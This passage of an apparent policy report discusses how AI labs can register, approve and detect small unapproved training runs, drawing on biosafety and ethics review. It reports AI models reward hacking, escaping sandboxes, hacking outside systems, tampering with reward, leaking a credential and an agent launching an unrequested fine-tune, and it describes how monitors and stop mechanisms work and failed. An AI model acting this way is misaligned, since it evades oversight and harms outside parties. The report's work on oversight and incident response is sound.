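They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew. The comparison was between Transformers and LSTMs, an older design. At a fairly easy target for loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Projected to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the advantage reached 352. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6:

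352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper gives the total as 3,360. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 may come from better data or from innovations the paper did not test.

The projection is the weak point because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a thirty-fourth as many as the weekend run's model, and a small error in how fast the advantage grows would change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also note that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. Their work stops at 2023 and leaves out RL.

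If they are right, a weekend run is an unreliable test of an idea. A change that looks modest on a small model may matter a great deal on a large one, and some changes might look harmful at first. The researcher concluded that her data ordering "does not work", but she learned only that it does not work at 1 billion parameters.

These findings are compatible with Barnett's, because the compute an experiment needs is separate from the size of the eventual benefit. The Transformer took little compute to test and already looked better at that scale, though its first experiments could not show how large the advantage would become. The Chinchilla rule required larger experiments, which used about 1 × 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to 875 weekend runs. An earlier version of the rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small.

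*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models, but suggests this may be because developers were increasing their compute and looking for methods that suit large scale. Under a tight compute limit, they might have found different methods. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. This possibility weakens any claim that small experiments inherently cannot produce much.

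The disagreement has large consequences for how soon small runs might become dangerous in themselves. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP used about 83,000 times as much compute as the weekend run. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year at every scale, the number of years until a weekend run could match that model is

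ln(83,000) / ln(g)

At a factor of 3 a year, the wait is about ten years, and at 60 it is less than three. But Gundlach and colleagues combined their own measurements with rough estimates for better data and other changes, and found only about a 76-fold gain at very small scale between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of about 1.5 a year, which would make the wait 29 years. The weekend run is larger than the scale they used for that figure, so a realistic rate is probably above 1.5. None of these numbers is a forecast, since nobody knows whether a model with 1 billion parameters could ever do what today's largest models can.

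Even if small experiments produce important advances, the lack of approval is rarely what makes them dangerous. A discovery has the same effect on later models whether or not the lab approved the experiment, and approved experiments presumably far outnumber unapproved ones. The exception is work the lab has deliberately ruled out, for example because it judged a training method too risky to develop. A single small run could defeat the purpose of that decision, and people would still know the result after the weights were deleted.

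### The chance of an accident

Rare accidents become likely if people take the same risk often enough. If each run has a probability p of causing a serious incident, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000 and there are a thousand runs, this gives 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. A lab that would accept the risk of one run might hesitate to accept the risk of a thousand.

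The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and it must be far too high for an ordinary job. Users of Meta's research clusters run more than 10,000 jobs a day, so at that rate they would have caused a serious incident on most days, and somebody would surely have noticed. The average also describes most runs poorly. Suppose that 990 of the thousand runs each have a one-in-a-million chance of an incident, while the other ten give an unreleased model open internet access and each have a 1 in 100 chance. The total risk is almost the same, at 9.7%, but without those ten runs it falls to 0.1%.

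Independence is the other doubtful assumption. Runs at one lab often use the same network, the same login system and the same job templates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the lab's sandbox has a hidden flaw. If it does, every run has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an incident, and if it does not, no run causes any. The average risk per run is still 1 in 10,000, but the pattern is quite different:

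| Assumption about the 1,000 runs | Average number of incidents | Chance of at least one | Chance if the lab halves the number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal risks | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Hidden flaw that all runs share | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When the risk comes from a possible shared flaw, an incident is less likely, but if the flaw exists, the lab should expect about ten incidents instead of one. Halving the number of runs hardly reduces the chance of an incident, because 500 runs are still more than enough to hit the flaw. Repairing the sandbox removes the risk completely. A clean record gives little reassurance, because a careless change to the network could introduce the flaw next month.

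Several incidents in 2026 fit the shared-flaw pattern better than the independent one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three cases in which its models gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. All three arose from a misconfiguration in an outside company's evaluation environment, which left internet access open when it should have been closed. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. OpenAI's agents likewise got out through a software service that many jobs shared. These incidents show that one mistake in shared equipment can cause several accidents. They are no guide to how often a small unregistered run would cause an incident, because they occurred in authorised evaluations of powerful models with their usual safeguards removed or reduced.

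The risk from a thousand unapproved runs at a lab therefore depends more on how many could do serious damage, and on which piece of equipment would let several fail at once, than on the total number.

### Faults that collect in one model

Many people help build a large model, each contributing a dataset, some code or a set of training tasks. A small fault in any of these can enter the finished model along with thousands of others. The best public account of this concerns reinforcement learning environments at Anthropic. An environment is a task together with the software that scores the model's attempts. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

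Anthropic had monitored its environments for this problem across several generations of models, but by spring 2026 staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them. The problem had already affected a model called Mythos Preview during training in February. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The behaviour had spread from environments that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

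Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard not to reward or penalise this text, because a model that learns to make its reasoning look good may learn to hide what it is really doing. Engineers traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind the environments, and also found other problems caused by untidy code that had built up.

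In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Teams rebuilt the software, set a common specification and asked the owner of each environment to test and repair it. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks, and allowed them back only after repair. Even with the new checks, human reviewers have sometimes wrongly dismissed an automated monitor's warning about a faulty environment, which then stayed in training longer than it should have.

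To find out what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its real environments. In each, a model had already exploited the scoring during a real run, or reviewers had found that one could. The company then tested the trained model in simulated situations, some of which drew on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated computer systems, both inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy the software scoring it. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

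That is strong evidence that faulty environments can together produce dangerous behaviour in one model, but weaker evidence about how many it takes. Anthropic compared the model trained on all 80 environments with the same model before that training, which does not show whether eight would have been enough, or whether 80 would do as much harm when mixed with hundreds of sound ones. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so nothing real was at stake, and a model that noticed this might have acted differently. Anthropic also believes that its quality control helped to keep its released models from behaving this way, though it has an interest in reaching that conclusion. It does not claim that cheating in training caused all of the summer's incidents.

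All of this work was authorised, so the account is no evidence that unapproved work is worse than approved work. Many of the faults got through because reviewers had too much to check. If anything, this gives managers reason to doubt that an approval step will solve the problem, since a tired reviewer with a long queue can approve a faulty environment as easily as a sound one.

A small model trained over a weekend and kept in a private folder adds nothing to the lab's flagship model, and neither would a thousand of them. That changes when other people start to use what an unregistered run produced, whether a dataset or a fine-tuned copy of a model. The output of a ten-dollar job then enters a system that cost many millions, and that output has not passed the checks that approved contributions go through.

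The damage is harder to repair without a record. Anthropic could ask the owners of its environments to test them because it knew who the owners were. It could discard three days of training because it had an earlier copy of the model and some idea of which environments had caused the bad habit. If the cause had been an unregistered dataset, the engineers might have found the odd behaviour without knowing where it came from.

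### Which concern has the best support

Of the four ways small runs might add up to a large risk, the accumulation of faults in one model has the strongest evidence. A detailed account describes it happening, and in one experiment such faults produced severe misbehaviour, although both come from the same company and from authorised work. Shared flaws come next, because the incidents of 2026 were real, but nobody has measured the chance that an ordinary small run will trigger one. The evidence that small runs add up through the knowledge they produce is mixed. Experiments using little compute have led to very important advances, but they now account for a smaller share of the improvements developers adopt, and approval seldom changes what a discovery makes possible. Almost nothing supports using the total compute of unrelated runs as a measure of danger.

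A manager with a list of fifty unapproved runs should therefore begin by finding out whether anyone has reused a model, dataset or code from them, rather than by totalling their GPU-hours. She should first check anything that has reached the flagship model.

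## Setting approval rules and finding unapproved runs

A lab can check whether an unapproved run has affected its flagship model only if it knows the run took place. Requiring permission for every run would halt research, so it is more workable to record every run and hold very few for approval.

### Register every run, delay a few

Under this scheme, a researcher fills in a short form when she launches a run, and the scheduler rejects any job without a register entry. She states the starting model, the data, which tools and network the model can reach, where any new weights will go and, in one sentence, what the run is for. Otherwise, a reviewer would have to reconstruct most of this later using the six questions for judging a run. The scheduler can fill in her name, the time and the number of GPUs.

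The form should ask researchers for facts about the run, not their opinion of its risk. Researchers who have to choose between "low risk" and "high risk" will usually choose "low risk", and often believe it. If they name the model and the data instead, software can apply the lab's rules and assign the run to one of three routes.

| | Start at once | Review | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical run | New or public model, ordinary data, no tools, no outside network | An unreleased model, sensitive data, tools or outside network access | A dangerous combination of these, or a method the lab has ruled out |
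| What the researcher provides | The register entry | The entry and a paragraph on what could go wrong | A written safety argument, test results and a plan for stopping the run |
| Who decides | Software, using fixed rules | One trained reviewer from outside her team | Two named senior people, one of them from safety or security |
| Time allowed | Seconds | One working day | One week |

The weekend run would start at once. The researcher who wanted to fine-tune an unreleased frontier model on fiction would need a review, and the reviewer would probably agree if the researcher saved the fine-tuned model in a private folder and tested whether it still refused harmful requests. The afternoon evaluation, which let the same model run code and access the open internet, would need sign-off.

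The lab has to define a sensitive model precisely enough for software to recognise one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a test that a lab could borrow. The guide recommends that developers report to regulators on any internal system that is riskier than everything they have released. A system may qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. A "helpful-only" model, which is trained to comply with any request, would meet the test even if the developer had already released the ordinary version.

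The scheme also needs clear rules on what counts as permission. A supervisor's informal encouragement should not count until the supervisor records it in the register, and nobody, however senior, should approve their own run. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the request should pass to a deputy, so that a late response neither approves the run nor blocks it indefinitely.

Labs already have people who make the most serious decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for frontier capabilities, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process could handle a few approvals a month, but it would be far too slow for approving a three-hour fine-tune.

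### How biologists sort their experiments

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) recommends that AI companies learn from the security practices of nuclear and biological research. Biology is the more useful comparison for small experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. The guidelines sort experiments by risk, and a biosafety committee at each institution applies them.

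A University of Washington summary gives examples. Cloning DNA in a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* is exempt. Researchers who put recombinant DNA into other microbes of the lowest risk group must notify the committee when they begin, but need not wait for an answer. If they modify a microbe from the next risk group, which can cause disease, they need the committee's approval before they begin. A few kinds of experiment, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, also require approval from NIH.

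The guidelines are a condition of federal funding, not a law. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that receives federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including projects funded by others. The paper also reports that Congress never passed any of the bills proposed to regulate the field, partly because the guidelines worked well. An AI lab owns the GPUs its researchers use, so it can similarly make registration a condition of using them.

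Institutions often add their own requirements to national rules. National rules let a biologist clone DNA in the standard *E. coli* strain without telling anyone. According to Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021), she must register the experiment there even though it is exempt. At the University of Mississippi, she must wait for the committee's approval. Registration takes little effort and gives the university a complete list, which is also the reason to register every run at an AI lab. Waiting for approval removes most of the benefit of an exemption. AI labs should expect similar pressure to require approval for more runs, because a manager who adds a run to the review list will seldom be blamed for the delay.

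NIH may soon replace its guidelines with a policy that covers a wider range of biological hazards. It published a draft in August in its *Request for Comment* (2026). All three of the draft's categories of research would need approval before work starts, so researchers could no longer start some work just by giving notice. In exchange, one committee member or a small group could approve lower-risk work on the committee's behalf. The current guidelines do not allow this, according to NIH's comparison of the two systems (NIH, 2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, records that the comment period closed on 19 October and that NIH was still considering the draft in November. The current guidelines therefore still apply.

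Delegated approval would work well for a lab's middle route, because one person can answer within a day, which a committee usually can't do. The draft contains other rules worth copying. Committee members may not vote on projects they are involved in, and the full committee hears about every delegated approval. An approval lasts up to three years, but the researcher must go back to the committee if she makes a change that might affect the work's risk.

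It would be a mistake for an AI lab to stop letting researchers start runs by giving notice, without waiting for approval. An AI researcher may start several quite different runs in a day, whereas a biologist can work for years under one approval.

The draft treats a missing approval as serious even if the experiment was harmless. If a researcher fails to obtain the committee's approval, the institution must tell NIH within 24 hours and later publish a report. By contrast, the institution deals locally with a laboratory animal bite if it happens at one of the two lower biosafety levels and first aid is enough. The draft also encourages institutions to send confidential reports of near misses to a new national centre. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless someone caught an infection or something escaped into the environment.

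Fifty years of guidelines in biology show that tiered approval can last and that researchers can work under it, but nobody seems to know how often biologists skip the approval they need. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* called for a national database of accidents and near misses, modelled on the one American aviation uses, and noted that many institutions were reluctant to share such information.

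### What ethics review costs

Better figures on delay are available for research on human participants. American universities and hospitals send these studies to an institutional review board, which checks that participants face no unreasonable risk. Some studies are exempt, others get "expedited" review by one or a few members, and the rest go to the full board.

Expedited review can take almost as long as full review. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* reports that expedited studies at one academic medical institution took an average of 51 days from submission to approval, against 60 days for studies that went to the full board. One expedited study took 341 days. A separate route saves little time if its requests wait in the same queue for the same staff.

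Preparing the application can take longer than the review. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed the same quality-improvement study through the review boards of 14 sites. Twelve boards expedited it and two took it to a full meeting. Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit the application, and approval then took an average of 14 days. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may explain the slow submissions. A lab should therefore measure approval time from when a researcher opens the form, so that it counts preparation as well as review.

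*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* found that the number of additional reviews a study needed, such as separate checks of its science or biosafety, influenced total approval time more than anything else. A lab should therefore give each request to one reviewer who can consult security or legal staff, rather than send it to each department in turn. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that boards underuse the exempt category, which would suit most social and behavioural studies. Exemptions save no time if cautious staff hesitate to apply them, which is a good reason to let software decide which runs start at once.

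Waiting times that are tolerable in medicine would be far too long for small AI experiments. At the institution where expedited approval took 51 days, studies that recruited participants stayed open for an average of 43 months, so the wait added about 4% to their length. For an AI run of ten and a half hours, a 4% wait would be about 25 minutes.

### The cost in hours

Suppose that researchers at a lab start 2,000 runs a week. Registering a run takes two minutes, and 5% of runs need a review that takes an hour. The weekly cost in hours is

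2,000 × (2/60) + 2,000 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 67 + 100 = 167

If four runs a week also need sign-off from two senior people, who each spend three hours on a run, that adds 24 hours. The weekly total is then 191 hours, or about five full-time staff. Reviewing all 2,000 runs for an hour each would take 2,000 hours, or 50 full-time staff, and most of that time would go to experiments like the weekend run.

The result depends mainly on the share of runs that need review, since each percentage point adds 20 hours of review a week. At a lab where a fifth of experiments use an unreleased model, reviews would take 400 hours a week. The lab could reduce this by approving common types of run in advance. If a team runs the same evaluation in the same sandbox on every new version of a model, a reviewer can approve the whole series once and look at it again when something changes.

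Two minutes is also too long if researchers must spend it on every job. At 11,600 jobs a day, the rate on Meta's research clusters, registration would take about 2,700 hours a week, far more than the reviews. Researchers should instead fill in the form once per experiment and attach its number to each of the experiment's jobs. The scheduler can copy the details to each job's entry and require a new form only if the model, data, tools or network access change.

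Waiting for approval is probably a bigger burden than reviewing. If each of the 100 runs reviewed per week waits one working day, researchers wait a combined 100 working days for reviews that take 100 hours. They can do other work in the meantime, so they lose less than 100 days, but a lab that wants to reduce the burden should cut the waiting time before it shortens the form.

### Matching jobs to the register

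A register helps find unapproved runs only if somebody compares it with measured hardware use. Comparing only the totals can miss small runs. Suppose a cluster's meters show that jobs used 500,000 GPU-hours in a month, and the register's entries add up to 492,000. An accountant might attribute the 1.6% gap to crashed jobs and rounding, but 8,000 GPU-hours is enough for 96 weekend runs at 83 GPU-hours each, or about 2,700 of the three-hour fine-tuning jobs that can matter more.

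Even a gap of 0.1% between registered and actual GPU-hours would leave room for six weekend runs. Matching totals would not rule out unapproved runs either. If one team registered 1,000 GPU-hours and used only 900, someone else could use 100 hours without an entry and the totals would still match.

The lab should instead match each job in the scheduler's log to a named owner and a register entry, using software to list the jobs that lack either. If the scheduler enforces registration, this list should be very short, so an unmatched job usually means that some route to the hardware bypasses the scheduler's check or that the check has broken. Either is worth knowing about, even if the job was trivial. The lab can check stored models in the same way, since every set of weights on its systems should be traceable to the run that produced it.

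Matching does not show whether an entry is true. An auditor can check this by taking a random sample of runs that started at once and comparing what each researcher wrote with what her job did. If 2% of entries are seriously wrong, then by the formula for repeated accidents, a sample of 40 a week has a 55% chance of including at least one of them in the first week and a 96% chance over four weeks. At 15 minutes per entry, the checks take ten hours a week. That is a small amount of work to find out whether researchers understand the form, and most of the errors will probably be honest mistakes.

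### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a full account of how it approves small experiments. Both described changes to their internal monitoring in August 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run or other model use that involved tools.

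OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models. For the more advanced Astra, which OpenAI thinks may have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring for any use with tools. These requirements depend on the model's capability and its tools, not on compute, so they apply to small evaluations as well as large ones.

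The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and look at the model's actions and reasoning over the whole session. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under such a rule, the responders who let an evaluation continue in June would have had to pause it unless they could establish that nothing was wrong.

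OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. That is a large expense for a company but negligible for a small experiment. The afternoon evaluation with internet access used about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1.4 GPU-hours at the efficiency assumed for the weekend run, so monitoring it would cost less than a dollar. Even if generating text used the GPUs ten times less efficiently, monitoring would cost less than ten dollars.

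These rules leave out much of what a run register would cover. The weekend run involved no tools and no powerful model. The fine-tune on fiction used a powerful model but no tools and no RL, so OpenAI's published requirement would not apply to it either. The system also checks for bad behaviour by a model, not for missing approvals, so an unauthorised experiment in which the model behaves well gives no reason for an alert.

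One of Anthropic's measures is more relevant to unauthorised runs. At the end of August, the company was still building controls on internal inference so that employees cannot accidentally run agents (models that act on their own with tools) under weaker safeguards than its new standard. The word "accidentally" suggests that Anthropic is thinking of ordinary mistakes, such as a researcher starting an agent from an old configuration file. A technical default protects against such mistakes better than a policy document because it works even for employees who have never read the policy. Anthropic has not explained how the controls will work or whether a determined employee could override them.

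Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring, which examines records after the event, to most other internal use of frontier agents. It has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. Such measures limit what an unregistered run could do even if nobody noticed it. They also take staff away from other work, and Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, in addition to its spring freeze on changes to training environments.

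### Insider-risk indicators

Managers also need figures that show whether the rules are working. Delaney and colleagues list evidence that developers should report about insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal, misuse or sabotage a model. They arrange it under means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. The items on opportunity are the most useful for small experiments:

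- how many people can use each sensitive model, fine-tune it or copy its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable
- how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards
- whether the lab logs every interaction with these models and looks for unusual patterns
- which sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation

A lab can use this kind of count to decide who keeps access. If 900 employees can fine-tune the flagship model but only 70 did so in the last quarter, the lab can withdraw access from most of the other 830 and restore it on request. Fewer people could then run unapproved fine-tunes, and no one would have to review individual runs.

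Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report every violation of security rules, whether or not anyone established malicious intent. This would reveal a pattern of small breaches that managers had excused one at a time. But they list these violations as evidence of motive, and a missing register entry is usually poor evidence of that. A team with 12 unregistered runs may not have been trained on the new form. A lab that adopts this indicator should also record the reason for each breach, because otherwise people who forgot a form could be suspected of sabotage.

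They recommend that developers give this information to regulators in confidence, since a description of a lab's defences could help someone get past them. They also suggest quarterly updates, because many minor changes can add up to a much riskier system, for example when colleagues take turns modifying one model. None of these indicators would reliably expose a skilled spy, and according to the guide, even leading developers cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders.

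### The case for internal audit

The people who run the approval scheme are badly placed to judge it. A research director who sets the rules may also need an exception to meet a deadline. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that labs adopt internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they examine cannot easily suppress their findings.

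Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. Auditors can test what a model does, but this needs scarce specialists and delays releases, and the results go out of date quickly. They can test the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Much of this is ordinary IT auditing, and the results stay valid for longer. They can also examine who makes decisions and whether anyone can override them. This kind of audit costs least, and the arrangements it examines change slowest. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from labs.

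An audit of the run register would mostly concern systems. The auditor could pick 50 jobs from the scheduler's log and trace each to its entry and approval, then pick 50 approvals and check that the jobs stayed within them. She would also need to examine decisions, for example whether senior staff get exceptions that juniors don't. If she finds that a vice-president's team has registered nothing since March, she must be able to tell the board without asking the vice-president first.

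The main trade-off is between access and security. An auditor can learn the rules from policy documents, but she needs logs and code to check whether people follow them, and each additional person with that access is a security risk. Employees can see sensitive material more safely than outside consultants but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see.

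The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not require internal audit. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers extended beyond particular models and security certificates to company-wide controls.

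### Jobs that AI agents start

AI systems now start some runs themselves, but much of the above assumes that a person starts each one. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies may let their internal AI systems write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent on Friday to improve a disappointing result. By Monday it has started 30 jobs under her account, one of which fine-tuned a copy of the flagship model because that gave the best score. The log shows her name on every job, though she didn't know about any of them.

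That fine-tune is unauthorised, just as if she had started it herself, because the lab's rules required a review and nobody did one. Her responsibility is harder to judge, because it depends on what she told the agent, what access she gave it and whether the lab had warned her that it could do this.

A lab can make such cases rarer and easier to reconstruct by giving each agent its own identity. The log would then record both the agent that started the job and the person responsible for it. The agent should receive only the access its task needs, usually much less than the researcher has. It could start low-risk runs without review within a fixed GPU-hour budget, but a person would have to request a review for any other run. Delaney and colleagues similarly ask developers to report what their models can execute, with what privileges, and whether a model can extend its own access.

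An agent can fill in a registration form in seconds, but its runs still need reviewers. If agents increase the number of runs from 2,000 to 20,000 a week and 5% still need an hour's review, weekly review time rises from 100 hours to 1,000. The lab will be tempted to give that work to another model. This may be sensible for routine cases if someone measures how many bad requests the model catches and how often it raises false alarms. Delaney and colleagues single out AI involvement in approving training runs as something developers should disclose.

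Kwon and Casper object more fundamentally that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk when a system can call other systems, change the code they depend on and launch training that alters later models. A form completed at launch is one such checkpoint. It records what the agent intended, or what it wrote down, but the job may later change in ways the form doesn't cover. For agents with powerful tools, labs therefore need to combine registration with monitoring while the job runs.

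### The cost to research

Researchers have good reasons to dislike approval rules. Many useful experiments begin as a hunch, and a person who has to justify a hunch in writing may not bother. The lab will hear about every accident but will never see the results it lost this way. This is a strong argument against reviewing every experiment, but a much weaker one against requiring a two-minute form. The form may also help a researcher who can't yet say in one sentence what her run is for.

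Rules meant to make the lab safer may also slow down safety research more than any other work. People who study how models deceive their users or cheat in training have to work with models that do these things. They need versions with reduced safeguards, harmful data and sometimes an unreleased model, all of which require review. If a safety team starts 50 of the lab's 2,000 runs and 30 of them need review, the team accounts for 2.5% of the runs but nearly a third of the reviews.

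OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August, when it was moving research jobs into more secure environments and many had to wait. It gave priority to safety and alignment work. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while staff tested the safeguards with smaller training runs and evaluations, so small experiments were part of the safety work. A lab can protect such research by giving standing approval to well-contained setups and using reviewers who know the field. It should also publish each team's waiting times internally, so that a safety team can show when it is waiting much longer than others.

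Strict rules may also push researchers to bypass official channels, especially when the lab refuses them computing power. The best-known refusals involved OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Kahn's sources said in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that, and one said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

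These events predate OpenAI's current rules and are evidence of refusals, not of unapproved runs. It is reasonable to worry that refusals lead to unapproved runs, but nobody has publicly tested this.

A lab can still reduce the temptation by separating decisions about computing power from decisions about safety. A manager may refuse a request because the GPUs are needed elsewhere, and a reviewer may refuse one because the experiment is unsafe. If neither explains the refusal, a researcher who later finds an idle server can easily persuade herself that the only objection was a shortage of GPUs. With a written reason, she would know whether the objection was about safety. A small allowance of GPU-hours for any registered low-risk idea would also let her test it without asking a manager for computing power.

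## The first days after an unapproved run is found

A lab that compares its scheduler's log with its register will eventually find a job that nobody approved. One person should then lead the inquiry, but not the researcher's manager, who may have approved the run in conversation. The investigator decides whether to stop the run, preserves the evidence, traces what the run touched, looks for similar runs, interviews the researcher and works out who else needs to know. The order matters because some early mistakes cannot be undone, though in an urgent case the investigator may have to take several of these steps at once.

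### Stopping the run

If the run is still going, the investigator can let it continue, pause it, cut it off from the network or end it. A small model training on ordinary text can safely continue for an hour while she looks for the run's owner. If the model has tools or outside access, it may do something irreversible in that time, so she should first cut its network connection, then save the job's state, and then end the job. Ending the job first may erase its temporary files and the record of the session.

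The more common mistake is probably to wait. Responders who have traced a job to a colleague may think they understand it and let it run, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with an evaluation on 27 June. OpenAI has since promised to settle who may pause work, who isolates systems, who notifies affected parties and who approves a restart. For a small unapproved run, the engineer on call should be able to pause the job without asking anyone, since a mistaken pause wastes only a few GPU-hours.

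### The failed stop of 20 September

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI had a real test of how quickly it could stop a run, though the run was authorised and the cause was a model, not a researcher. During a training exercise that OpenAI meant to keep offline, the model reached the internet and sent an outside chatbot one trivial test question and then 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

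*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) takes its timings from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the same sequence, with the alert "within 15 minutes". Both accounts rely on OpenAI, so neither independently confirms the other.

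The run therefore ended about 162 minutes after the first query, and 147 of those minutes came after a person had acknowledged the alert. Faster detection could have saved at most 12 minutes. If OpenAI's August targets applied to this run, the alert came well within the 30-minute limit for alerts, but staff took about five times the 30 minutes allowed to rule out a false alarm or pause the work.

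It is unclear from the press accounts what staff did in the meantime. Staff may have trusted the automatic stop, lacked permission to end the run, or underestimated its urgency. Each would call for a different remedy. The response was at least faster than in July, when responders began stopping an evaluation five and a half hours after it triggered an alert on the 19th. That alert, however, did not immediately point to the evaluation.

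A lab can find such a fault before an incident by starting a harmless job, triggering the automatic stop and timing it. It can then switch the automatic stop off and time a person stopping the job by hand. Two days before OpenAI's stop failed, California's governor signed an order that calls for a kill switch for frontier models and regular checks on it, according to Stan.

### Preserving the evidence

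The investigator should copy the evidence before anyone repairs or cleans up anything. She needs the scheduler's log, the script that launched the job, the code and data it used, any saved weights, the records of network traffic and file access, and any messages in which someone may have approved the run. Many systems delete logs automatically after a few weeks, so she should switch that off for these records. She can also record a hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents, to check later whether anyone has altered it.

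Storage is rarely an obstacle, since the weights from the weekend run take up only 2 gigabytes.

An embarrassed researcher may delete the model to put things right, or a manager may tell her to because deletion seems responsible. The lab then can't test whether the model still refused harmful requests. Someone may also add the missing register entry and backdate it. A late entry is useful, but it should show the date it was written.

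Preserved weights remain as dangerous as before, so only the investigators should have access to them, and the lab should set a date for deleting them. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders took the compromised software service offline but kept its storage. Keeping the storage probably helped the company establish later that agents had first written a file there on 20 April, almost eleven weeks earlier.

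### Tracing the run and others like it

The six questions for judging a run are also a good guide to tracing it. The investigator should answer them from logs wherever she can. Logs can show which files the job opened, which addresses it contacted and which accounts later read its output folder. Searching the lab's storage for the hash of the weights will find only exact copies, so she also has to ask everyone who opened the folder whether they merged the model or trained it further.

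The investigator also has to check what the run did beyond its intended task. TechSpot reported that one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved an internal model that tried to cheat on a theorem-proving task and published a researcher's GitHub token, which works like a password, in a public repository. An investigator who examined only the theorem would have missed the leaked token. If a job with tools could read a password and reach the internet, the lab should replace the password without waiting for signs of misuse.

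The investigator should look for all runs that used the same gap in the lab's controls, not just this researcher's. If she looks only at this researcher's jobs, she may conclude that the researcher is unusual when half the team does the same. A wide search also shows how common the problem is. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude had internet access and found three incidents in which Claude had hacked real companies. Knowing the total lets readers judge the three incidents as a rate, about one per 47,000 runs.

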